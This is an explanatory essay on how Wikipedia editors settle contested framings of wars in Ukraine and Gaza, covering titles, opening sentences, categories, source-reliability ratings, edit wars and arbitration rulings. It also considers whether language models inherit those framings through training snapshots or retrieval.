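# How Wikipedia's disputed framing of wars reaches language models

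## How Wikipedia covers wars and how its text reaches language models

Wikipedia is a free online encyclopedia that volunteers write and edit. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (Johnson, Liou and colleagues, 2025) reports that it receives more than 15 billion article views a month. Most of these researchers work for the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts the site. A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large collection of writing and uses them to produce text. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Developers train the models on copies of Wikipedia, and many assistants also look up its pages while they compose an answer.

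Some of Wikipedia's most widely read articles are about wars. Kurek, Budak and Gilbert (2024) report in *Wikipedia in Wartime* that the English-language article "Russian invasion of Ukraine" drew more than 50.6 million views in 2022, making it the second most viewed article of the year. Editors who agree on what happened in a war may still disagree about what to call it, what to mention first, what to emphasise and which sources to trust. These choices make up an article's framing, which can favour one side even when every stated fact is accurate. A framing is contested if a party to the conflict, or a substantial body of sources, rejects it. Language models may pass contested framings on to people who never open the article or see the argument behind it.

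### How editors write an article on a war

Volunteers write Wikipedia under rules they set themselves, and no editor-in-chief approves the text. The most important rule for a war article is the neutral point of view, which requires editors to represent the significant views published in reliable sources, in proportion to their prominence in those sources. Editors call this proportion "due weight". It does not mean equal space for each side or a position halfway between them. Johnson and colleagues explain that editors must summarize the sources impartially, so if the sources are mostly harsh about one party, a faithful summary will be too.

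The rule also covers tone. Editors should not state opinions as facts or facts as opinions. Much of the arguing over war articles is about which of these errors a given sentence would make.

Wikipedia has a verifiability policy alongside its neutrality policy. It requires that readers be able to check that information comes from a reliable source. Editors cannot add a claim without such a source, even if they are certain it is true. Quotations, and any claim that someone has challenged or probably will, need a citation in the text. The framing of an article therefore depends heavily on which outlets editors accept as reliable.

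Editors debate each outlet's reliability on a public noticeboard, and English Wikipedia keeps a list of the conclusions about frequently discussed outlets. The ratings include "generally reliable", "generally unreliable" and "deprecated", which rules out nearly all use. Bias alone does not disqualify an outlet. A one-sided government website, for example, can still be a reliable source for that government's position. Johnson and colleagues stress that editors judge reliability in context and treat the list as a summary of past consensus, with exceptions.

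Wikipedia's ratings of source reliability matter a great deal in a war. English Wikipedia's editors had already rated the Russian state outlets RT, Sputnik and TASS generally unreliable before the invasion of February 2022, and they accept TASS only as a source for the Russian government's own statements. Kurek and colleagues interviewed 13 experienced editors of articles on the war, many of whom believed that these ratings had kept Russian state narratives out. But one said that if a Ukrainian counteroffensive was failing and the accepted outlets were reluctant to report it, Wikipedia could not report it either. Both effects follow from the due weight rule, which gives views space in proportion to their coverage in reliable sources. Outlets rated unreliable don't count towards that proportion, so any slant the remaining outlets share passes into the article without breaking the rules.

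Editors first take disagreements to the article's talk page, a public page for discussing it. The talk page of the main invasion article filled more than five archives in the first week. Undoing another editor's change is called a revert, and two editors who keep reverting each other without reaching agreement are in an edit war, which the rules forbid. If discussion on the talk page stalls, an editor can open a request for comment, a formal discussion that invites people from outside the dispute and lasts 30 days by default. Someone who took no part in it then usually writes up the consensus, judging the arguments by policy as well as counting how many people support each side. According to Wikipedia's *Requests for comment/FAQ*, editors opened about two requests a day in 2024, and five to 20 participants is not unusual, though on rare occasions there are several hundred. A fairly small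 group can therefore settle the wording of an article that millions of people read.

English Wikipedia adds restrictions for "contentious topics", where disruption has been persistent. Administrators, who are elected editors with extra powers, may restrict a disruptive account in such a topic without first opening a case. Eastern Europe has had this status since 2007, so the invasion article fell under it as soon as it was created. Within 12 hours an administrator had also put the article under "extended confirmed" protection, which limits editing to accounts that are at least 30 days old and have made more than 500 edits. In October 2022 editors extended the protection to every article on the war, and barred newer accounts from creating articles on it or joining internal project discussions. Kurek and colleagues found only four other topics under such blanket protection: Israel-Palestine,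 Armenia-Azerbaijan, the Kurds and Kurdistan, and antisemitism in Poland.

The threshold filters out newcomers but does much less to stop partisans who know the rules. The interviewees found these experienced editors, on both sides, harder to deal with than anonymous vandals. They also thought that the main invasion article was in fairly good condition but that more remote articles were not. One administrator contrasted the dozens of articles that many editors watch with the hundreds of thousands in the topic area that nobody watches. When asked how Wikipedia had coped overall, six of the 13 interviewees were broadly satisfied, three were lukewarm, three were mostly negative and one gave no verdict. All were committed insiders, whom the researchers picked partly for constructive conduct on the talk page, and a disappointed newcomer might well give a different account.

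The Arbitration Committee, elected by English Wikipedia's editors, is the highest body in the system. It can ban an editor from a topic or from the whole site, but it rules only on conduct, not content. In January 2025 it barred eight editors from the Israel-Palestine topic for their behaviour, without deciding what the articles should state. Wikipedia's article on its own coverage of the conflict describes six of them as "pro-Palestine" and two as "pro-Israel". The Wikimedia Foundation leaves editorial decisions to the volunteers and, according to its researchers, intervenes directly only in rare legal or safety cases. Readers and governments therefore have nowhere to appeal for a final ruling on whether an article is neutral, and its text stands until a new consensus replaces it.

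### Separate encyclopedias

All of this describes the English edition. Wikipedia has more than 300 language editions, each with its own editors, articles and rules. An article in Hebrew or Ukrainian is usually not a translation of the English one. Editors may have written it from scratch, from sources that few English readers know, and later changes to one version do not carry over to the others. Johnson and colleagues looked for pages equivalent to the English neutrality policy and found them in 126 editions. Editors still interpret and enforce these policies differently from one edition to another. The University of Technology Sydney's *Wikipedia is built on a “neutral point of view”* (2025) reports that in March 2025 the Foundation, which usually stays out of such matters, set up a working group to standardise the policies across what it counts as 342 versions.

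A source rating also applies only within one language edition. In April 2022 EU vs Disinfo, a European Union project against Russian disinformation, found references to four pro-Russian outlets in at least 625 Wikipedia articles, 136 of them in the Russian edition and 70 in the Arabic. By then, the English edition had removed most of its references to these outlets and blacklisted two of them.

Editors also work under very different pressures. According to Wikipedia's article on its coverage of the Russo-Ukrainian war, the Russian media regulator threatened in March 2022 to block the site over the Russian-language article on the invasion, and Russian courts later fined the Wikimedia Foundation several times for refusing to delete material. In Belarus, the authorities arrested Mark Bernstein, an editor of the Russian edition who had written about the invasion, and a court sentenced him to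 three years of restricted freedom. The phrase "Wikipedia's framing" of a war is therefore imprecise. A model trained on several editions may learn from several framings of the same event, in unequal amounts.

### How a model learns from text and how it looks text up

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The developer assembles a huge collection of text, and the model predicts each word, or fragment of a word, from the words before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual text a little more probable. The standard penalty for a prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word. Suppose a sentence begins "In February 2022 Russia launched its" and continues with "invasion". If the model gave "invasion" a probability of 0.5, the penalty is 0.69; at 0.9, it is 0.11.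 If the text continues with "special military operation" instead, the adjustment makes that phrase more probable. The procedure does not separate the fact in a sentence from the name or emphasis that comes with it, since both are words to predict.

Mid-training is a shorter stage that follows. The model still learns by predicting text, but the developer selects the material more narrowly, for quality or for a particular skill. Much of this material is often synthetic, meaning another model wrote it. Some synthetic text rewords existing documents, for example by turning an encyclopedia article into questions and answers. A framing might survive this rewording even if none of the original sentences do, which would make its origin harder to recognise.

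Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of good answers, then have people or other models rate its attempts and adjust it to produce more answers like those that score well. At this stage developers also shape how the assistant handles disputed questions, and they may reward answers that set out several positions and name who holds each. An assistant trained this way might answer cautiously when asked directly who is to blame for a war, yet use one side's name for a battle when asked only for its date.

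Retrieval happens later, when the assistant answers a question, and does not change the model. The assistant sends a query to a search engine or database, receives passages from documents, and writes its answer with those passages in its context. The documents may include Wikipedia articles.

Training and retrieval use versions of Wikipedia from different times. For training, developers use a snapshot, a copy of the encyclopedia as it stood on one date. The Wikimedia Foundation publishes these regularly. Developers usually keep the article text and drop the talk pages and edit histories, so the training data contains the wording that prevailed on that date but not the dispute that led to it. It also includes neglected articles along with closely watched ones. In the first hours of the article on Russia's invasion of Ukraine, vandals changed the event's name in the summary box to "2022 Liberation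 of Ukraine". A snapshot taken before an editor reverted the change would have preserved it. Later corrections on the site do not alter existing snapshots or models already trained on them. Retrieval from the live page returns the current version, including any errors, although some systems search older stored copies.

### The inheritance argument

A model's answer inherits a framing if it carries the framing because text with that framing was in its training data. The case for believing that this happens with Wikipedia's articles on wars rests on four premises:

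1. Some articles on conflicts present a contested framing as settled.
2. Those articles enter training in quantities that matter.
3. Models learn framing, and not only facts, from such text.
4. Post-training does not remove it.

If all four hold, models' answers carry the framing. Each can fail separately, and evidence for one doesn't support the others.

Whether an article presents a contested framing as settled depends on its wording and its sources. Jimmy Wales, a co-founder of Wikipedia, complained in November 2025 that the English article "Gaza genocide" stated a highly contested claim in Wikipedia's own voice; other editors of the article criticised his comments. Defenders of such wording can reply that reliable sources have settled the matter and that hedging would present a fact as an opinion. Editors can present a contested framing as settled without breaking Wikipedia's rules or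 acting in bad faith. They avoid doing so when they set out the dispute and attribute each position to those who hold it.

A slanted article might still have little effect on training. The training data also includes news reports, official statements, books and forum posts about the same wars, and a few encyclopedia pages could be a negligible share of that text unless developers give Wikipedia extra weight by including it several times. Even a heavily used article might influence a model less than critics fear. The model could learn the date and place of a massacre from Wikipedia but take its usual vocabulary from the rest of its training data. Or it might learn to associate certain phrases with encyclopedia articles, and produce them mainly when someone asks for text in that style.

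Post-training could also remove the framing, but a change in some answers would not show that it had done so throughout. An assistant that lists both sides' positions when a user raises a famous controversy may have had no comparable training on an obscure village or militia. A test of the fourth premise would therefore also need ordinary factual questions, where neither the user nor the developer expects a dispute.

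The "because" in the definition of inheritance is also hard to establish. Wikipedia's rules require it to reflect reliable sources, and many of the same newspapers and reports may also be in a model's training data. If a model's answer and a Wikipedia article share a framing, both may have taken it from those sources, so the resemblance would be expected even if the model had not been trained on Wikipedia.

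Retrieval can also produce the same kind of answer, and it does not depend on premises 2 to 4. It requires only that the article contSains the framing, that the assistant fetches the article, and that the model keeps the framing in its answer. A model that had learned nothing about a war in training could still repeat Wikipedia's account of it. An edit could reach users within minutes and disappear from new answers once another editor reverted it.

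## Titles, opening sentences, categories and sources as framing

The first premise of the inheritance argument is that some Wikipedia articles present a contested framing as settled. This is a claim about wording. Testing it on a particular title or sentence requires distinguishing framing (the choice of names, order, emphasis and sources) from factual error, omission and undue weight.

In June 2024 Israeli forces freed four hostages at the Nuseirat refugee camp in Gaza in an operation that killed many Palestinians, and English Wikipedia soon had two articles about it. According to Wikipedia's own account of its coverage of the conflict, "2024 Nuseirat rescue operation" followed the official Israeli version, while "Nuseirat refugee camp massacre" relied on figures from the Gaza Health Ministry. An edit war broke out, and administrators restricted access to both pages. In January 2025 editors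 merged them under the title "Nuseirat rescue and massacre".

A wrong count of the hostages would have been a factual error, which anyone can settle by checking it against what happened. Leaving out the Palestinian dead, or the hostages, would have been an omission. Identifying undue weight requires surveying the reliable sources. Framing can occur without any of these faults. Two articles could contain the same facts in the same proportions, one titled "rescue" and the other "massacre", and leave readers with different ideas of what mainly happened. Framing is hardest to distinguish from omission, because an author who chooses what to emphasise can also leave a fact out entirely. A missing fact amounts to framing if its absence changes what the event appears to be, which is not true of most missing facts.

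### Titles

Under Wikipedia's policy on titles, if reliable sources mostly use one name for an event, editors adopt it even if it implies a judgement, as "Boston Massacre" does. If there is no such name, editors write a description, which has to be neutral. A large part of the argument over the "Gaza genocide" article was therefore about whether its title was a name or a description.

The article began on 29 December 2023 as "Allegations of genocide in the 2023 Israeli attack on Gaza". On 3 May 2024 editors opened a formal discussion of three replacements: "Gaza genocide question", "Gaza genocide accusation" and "Gaza genocide". Jewish Journal's *Wikipedia Editors Title Article “Gaza Genocide”* (2024) describes the discussion in detail. Supporters of "Gaza genocide" argued that reliable sources used that phrase most and that scholars had reached a consensus. They also pointed to titles such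 as "Tamil genocide", which they thought rested on weaker scholarship. Opponents replied that many sources disputed the accusation, so an unqualified title would break the neutrality rule, and that any similar titles also needed to be qualified or changed.

One piece of evidence was a Brookings poll of Middle East scholars, in which a third called Israel's actions genocide and 41% chose "major war crimes akin to genocide". The poll showed widespread condemnation, but not that most of these scholars would call those actions genocide.

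Joe Roe, an archaeologist who had not taken part in the discussion, closed it in July 2024. He counted roughly 23 editors for "question", 26 for "accusation" and 32 for "Gaza genocide". Some had backed more than one option, and he later estimated that about 31 editors favoured "Gaza genocide" and 27 favoured either of the other two. He gave less weight to comments that simply denied a genocide was happening, because they did not appeal to policy. He found a "rough consensus" for "Gaza genocide".

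Roe also explained that supporters of the title thought it only mentioned the phrase, while opponents thought it used the phrase to make a claim. An encyclopedia can have an article called "Extraterrestrial life" without asserting that any exists. The text was consistent with that defence in July 2024, when the first sentence reported that experts, governments, UN agencies and other organisations had accused Israel of genocide. Semafor's *Wikipedia founder says ‘Gaza genocide’ page lacked neutrality* (2025) noted that by November 2025 the Wikipedia article described, without attribution, Israel's "ongoing, intentional, and systematic destruction of the Palestinian people". Because that opening makes the claim directly, the title's defenders can no longer argue that the title only names a topic, and have to argue that reliable sources have settled the question.

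Every challenge to the title failed, including an appeal against Roe's decision and another attempt to rename the article in September 2024. JNS's *Wikipedia accused of anti-Israel bias for locking page title* reports that editors also rejected a proposal in August 2024 to freeze discussion of the title, so opponents remained free to try again. Editors had imposed such a freeze for three months on the article "Israel-Hamas war", which they renamed "Gaza war" in January 2025. The new title names the place instead of the belligerents, and neither title is inaccurate.

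Jimmy Wales's intervention over Wikipedia's "Gaza genocide" article in late 2025 was about its opening as much as its title. A draft article for The Signpost, a newspaper that Wikipedia editors write about the site, recounts the events. An administrator locked the page on 28 October. On 2 November Wales, writing in a personal capacity, objected on its talk page to the unattributed claim of genocide. He cited a clause in the neutrality policy that says editors cannot override the policy by consensus. He also asked editors to separate the reporting of conduct and casualties from the legal characterisation. Ynet's *Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales intervenes over ‘Gaza genocide’ page, citing anti-Israel bias* quotes the start of his suggested opening: "Multiple governments, NGOs, and legal bodies have described or rejected" the characterisation.

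The first editor to reply thought this was unfair to a community that had spent dozens of hours working out the existing text. Another asked why Wikipedia should give the views of partisan commentators and governments the same weight as those of largely impartial UN and human rights scholars. Wales answered that Wikipedia had to do so to be neutral, because major governments, analysts and NGOs were debating the issue and Wikipedia should document the debate without taking sides.

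Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia with Wales and left in 2002, made a similar objection two days later. In December the Council on American-Islamic Relations (CAIR), a Muslim civil rights group in the United States, and 42 other organisations urged the Wikimedia Foundation's trustees to block both men's efforts. Their letter, *Denial of Gaza Genocide by Wikipedia Founders* (CAIR, 2025), accused the two of genocide denial and attempted censorship. Some editors tried to have Wales barred from the topic, according to *Did Gaza Reunite Wikipedia's Founders?* in Pirate Wires, an outlet critical of Wikipedia. *Wikipedia bans co-founder indefinitely for promoting ‘anti-bias initiative’* (Bandler, 2026) reports that Wikipedia banned Sanger in June 2026. Editors said he had canvassed for support outside the site, which he denies. In November 2026 the article still opened with the wording Wales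 had objected to, with Israel's denial and the disagreement of some academics and governments several paragraphs further down.

The Russian government calls its attack on Ukraine a "special military operation" and presents it as lawful defence of the people of the Donbas. "Invasion" is the ordinary word for sending an army across a border to seize territory, and the outlets that English Wikipedia accepts as sources use it routinely. The Russian state tried to settle the choice of name by law. Wikipedia's account of its coverage of the war records that in spring 2022 the authorities put "Russian invasion of Ukraine" and several related articles on a list of forbidden sites. The Wikimedia Foundation was fined five million rubles in May and appealed, arguing that the information was factual and verified by volunteers. In July the media regulator ordered search engines to mark Wikipedia as a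 violator of Russian law. Neither the English nor the Russian edition adopted the Kremlin's term.

Even a spelling can frame a subject, though it asserts nothing that could be false. "Kiev" comes from the Russian form of the city's name and "Kyiv" from the Ukrainian, and Ukraine's government had campaigned for years for foreigners to use the latter. English Wikipedia's editors, following their rule about common usage, kept "Kiev" until September 2020, reasoning that English speakers mostly wrote it that way. They changed it after the Associated Press and other large news organisations had switched, so in practice news organisations' style desks decided when the name changed.

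### Opening sentences

An article's title names an event, and its first sentence defines it. In February 2026 an editor added one word to the first sentence of the article on the October 7 attacks, the Hamas-led assault on Israel in 2023, so that it described "a series of coordinated armed incursions from the blockaded Gaza Strip". The change met little resistance at first, but objections grew in August. On 11 September an editor opened a formal discussion, which was still going on in early October, according to The Jewish Press' *Outrage Over First Line of Wikipedia's Oct. 7 Entry* (2026).

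The editor who opened it argued that the blockade was a defining feature of the subject, that readers without background needed to know about it, and that the best sources supported the word. They cited the historian Rashid Khalidi and compared the case with the Warsaw Ghetto uprising, which they said nobody would describe without mentioning the regime it opposed. An opponent wrote that "the word suggests justification", and that readers might imagine a complete stoppage of food and supplies. Alyza Lewin of the Combat Antisemitism Movement, an advocacy group, told the news agency JNS that editors had added the word to try to justify the massacre. She also objected that the wording left out Hamas's diversion of humanitarian aid.

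Israel did blockade Gaza, and these arguments are only about where the article should mention it. Hamas officials have listed the blockade among their reasons for the attack, so using the word "blockaded" when defining the attack makes one of the attackers' stated motives part of the definition. An editor could have written "Hamas-ruled" instead, which is just as accurate but supports the opposite framing. Leaving out both adjectives is also a choice, but it lets the article discuss causes later and attribute each explanation to whoever gives it.

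*Damage Done* (2026), an Anti-Defamation League (ADL) report mostly about the edits of accounts it considers biased, criticises a larger rearrangement of the "Hamas" article. The ADL is an American Jewish organisation that campaigns against antisemitism and is itself a party to these disputes. According to a summary by Israel National News, *ADL: Wikipedia fails to fix distortions on Israel, Hamas, and Oct. 7* (2026), one editor moved most of the material on Hamas's antisemitism, human rights abuses, and use of human shields and child combatants into a separate article, "Criticism of Hamas", on 10 October 2023, three days after the attacks. Nearly a million people a day were then visiting the main article, and far fewer read the separate one. The ADL adds that the main article's introduction mentions only at its very end that governments designate Hamas a terrorist organisation.

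Editors could defend the move by pointing out that Wikipedia routinely splits long articles and leaves a summary behind. That would be a good answer if the summary was fair and told readers of the main article that these accusations exist. Either way, the material stayed on Wikipedia, so the complaint is about order and emphasis. The ADL separately accuses an editor of removing forensic documentation of the October 7 atrocities, including evidence of sexual violence, from the "Gaza war" article. If so, restoring the text would repair that omission, but an argument over what belongs in an introduction can't be settled that way.

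### Categories, lists and summary boxes

Editors file articles under categories, which appear as short labels at the foot of the page. An article is either in a category or not, and the label has no room for a citation or a qualifier such as "according to". Wikipedia's guideline therefore advises editors to keep categories uncontroversial and to prefer a list where a dispute is likely, because a list entry can include explanation and citations.

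"List of genocides" shows how much the entry rule matters. Until April 2024, its rule was to include events that significant scholarship recognised as genocides in line with the legal definition in the 1948 UN Genocide Convention. Editors then dropped the reference to the convention, arguing that the list should simply follow scholars, as other lists did. In July, after the renaming, they began discussing whether to add "Gaza genocide". Supporters argued that it met the rule and that the list already included disputed cases, such as Darfur. Opponents thought the accusation was too widely disputed and wanted to wait for the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that hears cases between states.

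The editor Stuart Marshall closed the discussion in September in favour of inclusion. As Jewish Journal's *Wikipedia Editors Add “Gaza Genocide” to “List of Genocides” Article* reports, he acknowledged that the matter remained contested but found that academics who called it genocide clearly predominated. He rejected the arguments that courts or the UN should decide and that general publications such as *The Economist* were more reliable than journals in "ideologically captured fields". "We follow the scholars," he wrote. One editor defended the decision as correct procedure but doubted that the sources were strong enough to state genocide in Wikipedia's own voice. The new entry began by reporting that others had accused Israel of genocide, but its inclusion in a list with that title carried no such attribution.

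Summary boxes at the top of articles have the same limitation. In late 2026, the box in the Gaza genocide article listed "State of Israel" in a field labelled "Perpetrator". The corresponding article about Hamas was titled "Allegations of genocide in the October 7 attacks", and its box named Hamas and its allies as "Accused". In 2024, critics had called the difference in titles a double standard. An editor experienced in moderating the topic replied that it need not be one if scholars mostly apply the word "genocide" to one case and not the other. That reply is consistent with Wikipedia's rules, but it depends entirely on an accurate survey of the scholars.

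English Wikipedia is stricter about "terrorist". Its style manual lists the word, along with "freedom fighter", among value-laden labels to avoid unless reliable sources widely use them to describe the subject. Even then, the sentence should say who uses the label. Category names also include this attribution, as in "Organizations designated as terrorist by the United States", so Hamas can appear there without Wikipedia itself calling it terrorist.

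On Wikipedia, "genocide" can appear without the attribution that "terrorist" needs. One possible justification is that genocide has an agreed legal definition and scholars who apply it, while governments define terrorism in ways that suit them. Israel's defenders would reply that genocide is a much graver accusation, and that the list's editors had dropped that legal definition.

Labels for territory are also disputed. The same summary box places the events in the "Israeli-occupied Gaza Strip". Israel holds that its occupation of Gaza ended when it withdrew in 2005. The ICJ advised in July 2024 that the withdrawal had not entirely released Israel from its obligations under the law of occupation. Labels also differ between language editions and change over time. In 2017 the English and Hebrew articles on Jerusalem called the city Israel's capital, while the Arabic one described it as a city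 in occupied Palestine that Israel claimed as its capital. In February 2021 editors of the Hebrew edition changed "occupation" to "rule" in the title of their article on the West Bank. In April 2023 a Moscow court fined the Wikimedia Foundation two million rubles for keeping a Russian-language article about the Russian occupation of Zaporizhzhia Oblast, a Ukrainian region that Russia claims to have annexed.

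### Sources

Each of these disputes depended on a survey of sources, and the ratings determine which outlets the survey includes. Editors usually settle a contested rating through a request for comment with four options: generally reliable, usable with additional considerations, generally unreliable, or deprecated.

In June 2024 editors rated the ADL generally unreliable on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. The administrator who assessed the consensus found substantial evidence that the ADL acted as a "pro-Israeli advocacy group" and had published misinformation it did not retract. The administrator also cited a habit of conflating criticism of the Israeli government with antisemitism. Later that month editors extended the rating to antisemitism where it overlaps with the conflict, such as the labelling of pro-Palestinian activists as antisemitic. They still accepted the ADL as a source on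 antisemitism unconnected with Israel or Zionism.

The ADL called the decision part of a campaign to delegitimise the organisation, and its chief executive, Jonathan Greenblatt, promised to persuade Wikipedia's leadership that it had misunderstood. James Loeffler, a historian at Johns Hopkins University, thought the editors had reacted to statements by the ADL's leaders, who in his view blurred anti-Zionism and antisemitism more aggressively than most researchers do. The rating directly affects framing, because whether a slogan or a protest is antisemitic is often the point in dispute, and editors can no longer cite the judgement of the best-known American organisation on one side of that question.

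Pro-Israel critics contrast the ADL's rating with that of Al Jazeera, the Qatari-funded broadcaster. English Wikipedia has long rated Al Jazeera generally reliable, with a note that many editors consider it biased on the Arab-Israeli conflict. The editor who writes The Wikipedia Flood, a blog about what its author sees as anti-Israel bias, told Jewish Journal that editors had "stacked the deck" by removing pro-Israel sources while keeping Al Jazeera, *The Guardian* and the UN. The two ratings are compatible under Wikipedia's rules, because the ADL's was about accuracy and Al Jazeera's note is about bias, which doesn't disqualify an outlet. The critics' case would be stronger if they showed that editors had excused Al Jazeera for the kind of errors they held against the ADL.

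Outlets with low reliability ratings can still be cited. In July 2024 the Gaza genocide article had several citations to Anadolu, the Turkish state news agency, and one to The Canary, a left-wing British site. Editors rate The Canary generally unreliable, and they rate Anadolu the same way on international politics and other controversial subjects.

In 2026, Wikipedia editors discussed the reliability of CBS News, whose reputation had not been in question before. The Wikipedia Flood, a blog hostile to the editors involved, traces the discussion to a remark by the new evening anchor, Tony Dokoupil, that the press put too much weight on the analysis of academics and elites and not enough on the average American. A longstanding administrator wrote that this seemed to mean disregarding experts, and that although nothing could be done yet, editors should watch CBS closely. In late June another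 editor opened a request for comment on the network's reliability under its editor-in-chief, Bari Weiss, and by 6 August it had reached no conclusion. By the blog's account, the worry began with the network's stated attitude to expertise, not with a false report. Wikipedia relies heavily on experts to judge how much weight a view deserves, so many editors will see an outlet that openly gives experts less weight as unreliable even if its reporting is accurate.

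### Majorities, courts and "both sides"

Following the majority of scholars is framing by the definition above, because it is a choice of sources. Some editors would object that it is just accuracy about what is known. Calling it framing is not a criticism, since every writer has to choose sources, and the choice may be a good one.

Marshall relied on scholars rather than courts, and relying on courts would have produced a different text. South Africa brought its genocide case against Israel at the ICJ in December 2023, and the proceedings will probably last until at least 2029. Until November 2026, when it ruled against Myanmar over the Rohingya, the court had never found a state responsible for committing genocide. Editors who always waited for its ruling would have had to write "alleged" about state-run genocides that few historians doubt. Scholars reach conclusions sooner, but some use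 broader definitions than the Genocide Convention's, which requires proof of intent to destroy a group as such. Scholars and courts may therefore mean different things by "genocide", and readers can't tell which meaning is intended when an article uses the word without attribution.

Editors also have to work out which view most scholars hold. One former editor described the survey of scholars behind the title and list decisions as a numbers game, in which the side with more people searching finds more sources. The survey included an opinion piece in *Le Monde* and an interview with Anadolu alongside academic work. The evidence grew considerably after the 2024 decisions. CAIR's letter cites Amnesty International (December 2024), the Israeli groups B'Tselem and Physicians for Human Rights (both July 2025), the International Association of Genocide Scholars (August 2025) and a UN commission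 of inquiry (September 2025). It also cites Human Rights Watch, which referred more narrowly to the crime against humanity of extermination and "acts of genocide". On this record, the wording Wales attacked in 2025 had firmer support than the milder 2024 text had when the title changed.

The framing is still contested, since Israel rejects "genocide", as Russia rejects "invasion". Several governments and a minority of scholars also dispute "genocide", while hardly any outlet that English Wikipedia accepts as a source disputes "invasion". A model that repeats either word without attribution adopts a contested framing, but it omits a substantial disagreement among sources only when it repeats "genocide".

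Wales's proposed opening is a framing too. "Described or rejected" makes the two positions grammatically equal and leaves out how many bodies hold each, and what kind. CAIR argues that the same "both sides" approach could legitimise Holocaust denial, denial of the Armenian genocide or belief in a flat Earth. The comparison is overdrawn, because no government or body of specialists defends a flat Earth, while some do dispute the finding about Gaza. But it does point to a real weakness in Wales's sentence, which would read the same whether experts were split evenly or ten to one.

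His objection to the missing attribution is harder to answer, but editors could meet it without adopting his sentence. They could open by saying that a UN commission and most genocide scholars who have published on the war conclude that Israel is committing genocide, that Israel and several other governments reject this, and that the ICJ has not ruled. This would still be a framing, since editors would have to choose whom to name first and defend the word "most". But readers would know who holds each position and could check whether "most" is accurate.

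## Edit wars and organised editing

One editor can carefully word the opening of a disputed article, and another can change it a minute later. A framing reaches readers, or a snapshot that a developer later trains on, only if it is on the page at the time. Its supporters therefore have to keep it there by undoing changes, winning discussions or outlasting the people who object.

### How wording stays in place

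On most Wikipedia pages, an editor who makes more than three reverts within 24 hours can expect a block. On articles about the Arab-Israeli conflict, the limit is one. Because the limit applies to each person, it favours the side with more people. If five editors want the word "blockaded" in an opening sentence and one wants it out, the one-revert limit lets that editor remove it once a day, while the other five can restore it five times between them. Administrators may punish the five for edit warring as a team, but they need some reason to think the editors are working together and don't just share an opinion.

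These limits move most disputes to the talk page, where existing wording has another advantage. If a discussion ends without a consensus, editors normally keep the text as it stood before the dispute, so defenders of established wording need only a deadlock. Challengers may also have to wait before trying again. In February 2025 an administrator barred further discussion of the disputed introduction to "Zionism" for 12 months. The ADL's *Editing for Hate*, published the following month, treats this as silencing debate, though editors who had already argued the point repeatedly might have welcomed the pause.

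The time editors can give to an article matters as much as how many editors there are. Stanford's *Inauthentic Editing* describes an "investment gap" between the volunteers who look after some six million articles and a careful manipulator who wants to change only a few. Sincere partisans benefit from the same gap. In *The ADL says Wikipedia contains antisemitic bias*, the computer scientist Loren Terveen told CNN's Clare Duffy that Wikipedia is "written and managed by the people who show up".

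### A measure of controversy

Counting reverts is the obvious way to find the articles that editors fight over, but it mostly finds vandalism, since editors revert vandals all day. In *Dynamics of Conflicts in Wikipedia* (2012), Taha Yasseri and colleagues count only mutual reverts, in which two editors have each undone the other's work on the article. They weight each pair by the experience of its less active member, measured in edits to that article. A quarrel between two regulars then counts for far more than one between a regular and a newcomer. They leave out the heaviest pair, which may be a personal feud, add up the rest and multiply by the number of editors involved:

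M = E × Σ min(Nᵢ, Nⱼ)

Here Nᵢ and Nⱼ are the two editors' edit counts, the sum runs over every mutually reverting pair except the heaviest, and E is the number of editors.

Suppose an article has four editors, who have made 400, 300, 50 and 10 edits to it. Three pairs have reverted each other: the first and second editors (a weight of 300), the first and third (50), and the second and fourth (10). Leaving out the heaviest pair and multiplying by the number of editors gives a score of (50 + 10) × 4 = 240. If the fourth editor reaches 100 edits, the score rises to (50 + 100) × 4 = 600, even without any more reverts.

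Yasseri and others later compared ten language editions. According to Kurek and colleagues' summary of that work, the fights were often about religion, politics and places. A high score shows that people fought, but not whether the resulting text is fair or slanted. The score also stops rising when one side gives up, which may be when the other side's framing has become secure. It stays at zero if only two people fight, so it can miss damaging disputes. *The colonization of Wikipedia*, a study of edit-warring camps across many conflict topics, closely examines an edit war between two senior editors that left articles throughout a topic area unbalanced.

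### What the Arbitration Committee decided

The Arbitration Committee, not the Wikimedia Foundation, barred the eight editors from the topic indefinitely when it closed its case "Palestine-Israel articles 5" on 23 January 2025. JTA's *Edit wars over Israel spur rare ban of 8 Wikipedia editors* describes six of them as pro-Palestinian and two as pro-Israel. According to Jewish Journal's *Wikipedia’s Supreme Court Topic Bans 8 Editors from Israel-Palestine Area* (2025), one of the two pro-Israel editors also received a suspended ban from the whole site, which a further complaint within 12 months could have brought into force.

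According to The Jerusalem Post, the conduct that the Committee punished included repeatedly overriding other editors' revisions, closing a debate unilaterally to cement a change, making personal insults and misrepresenting sources. Punishing misrepresentation comes closest to judging content, since somebody has to read the source to detect it. But whether an editor quotes sources correctly doesn't determine whether the article is fair overall.

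The Committee also created a restriction to curb persistent editing on the conflict. Bri (2025) explains in *Palestine-Israel articles 5 has closed*, published in The Signpost, that an editor under this restriction may make no more than a third of their edits on the topic in any 30-day period. The count covers articles, drafts and their talk pages. Someone who makes 300 such edits in a month could make 100 of them on the conflict. Press coverage of the ruling presented the 500-edit threshold as new too, but that threshold already applied to the topic when Kurek and colleagues published their study in 2024.

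Other rulings dealt with canvassing, or recruiting sympathetic people to a discussion. A motion on Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee noticeboard describes an effort to promote a pro-Israel point of view since at least October 2023, in which one or more banned editors canvassed discussions and asked others to make edits for them. According to Wikipedia's *Arbitration Committee* article, the Committee banned three editors over a pro-Israel campaign in early 2024. One already banned editor had been directing others to particular articles, including the one on human shields.

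The best-known case on the other side concerns Tech for Palestine, a pro-Palestinian network of technology workers. Jewish Journal published a 244-page dossier on a channel about Wikipedia that the network had on its server on Discord, a chat service. Jewish Journal's *Wikipedia's Supreme Court Bans Two Editors for Offsite Misconduct* (2025) reports that the Committee reviewed the dossier and announced in April 2025 that it had banned two editors from the entire site. Some editors called the decision toothless and slow. According to The Jerusalem Post, the Committee's findings of misconduct outside the site included making edits after canvassing requests and encouraging other users to "game" the 500-edit threshold.

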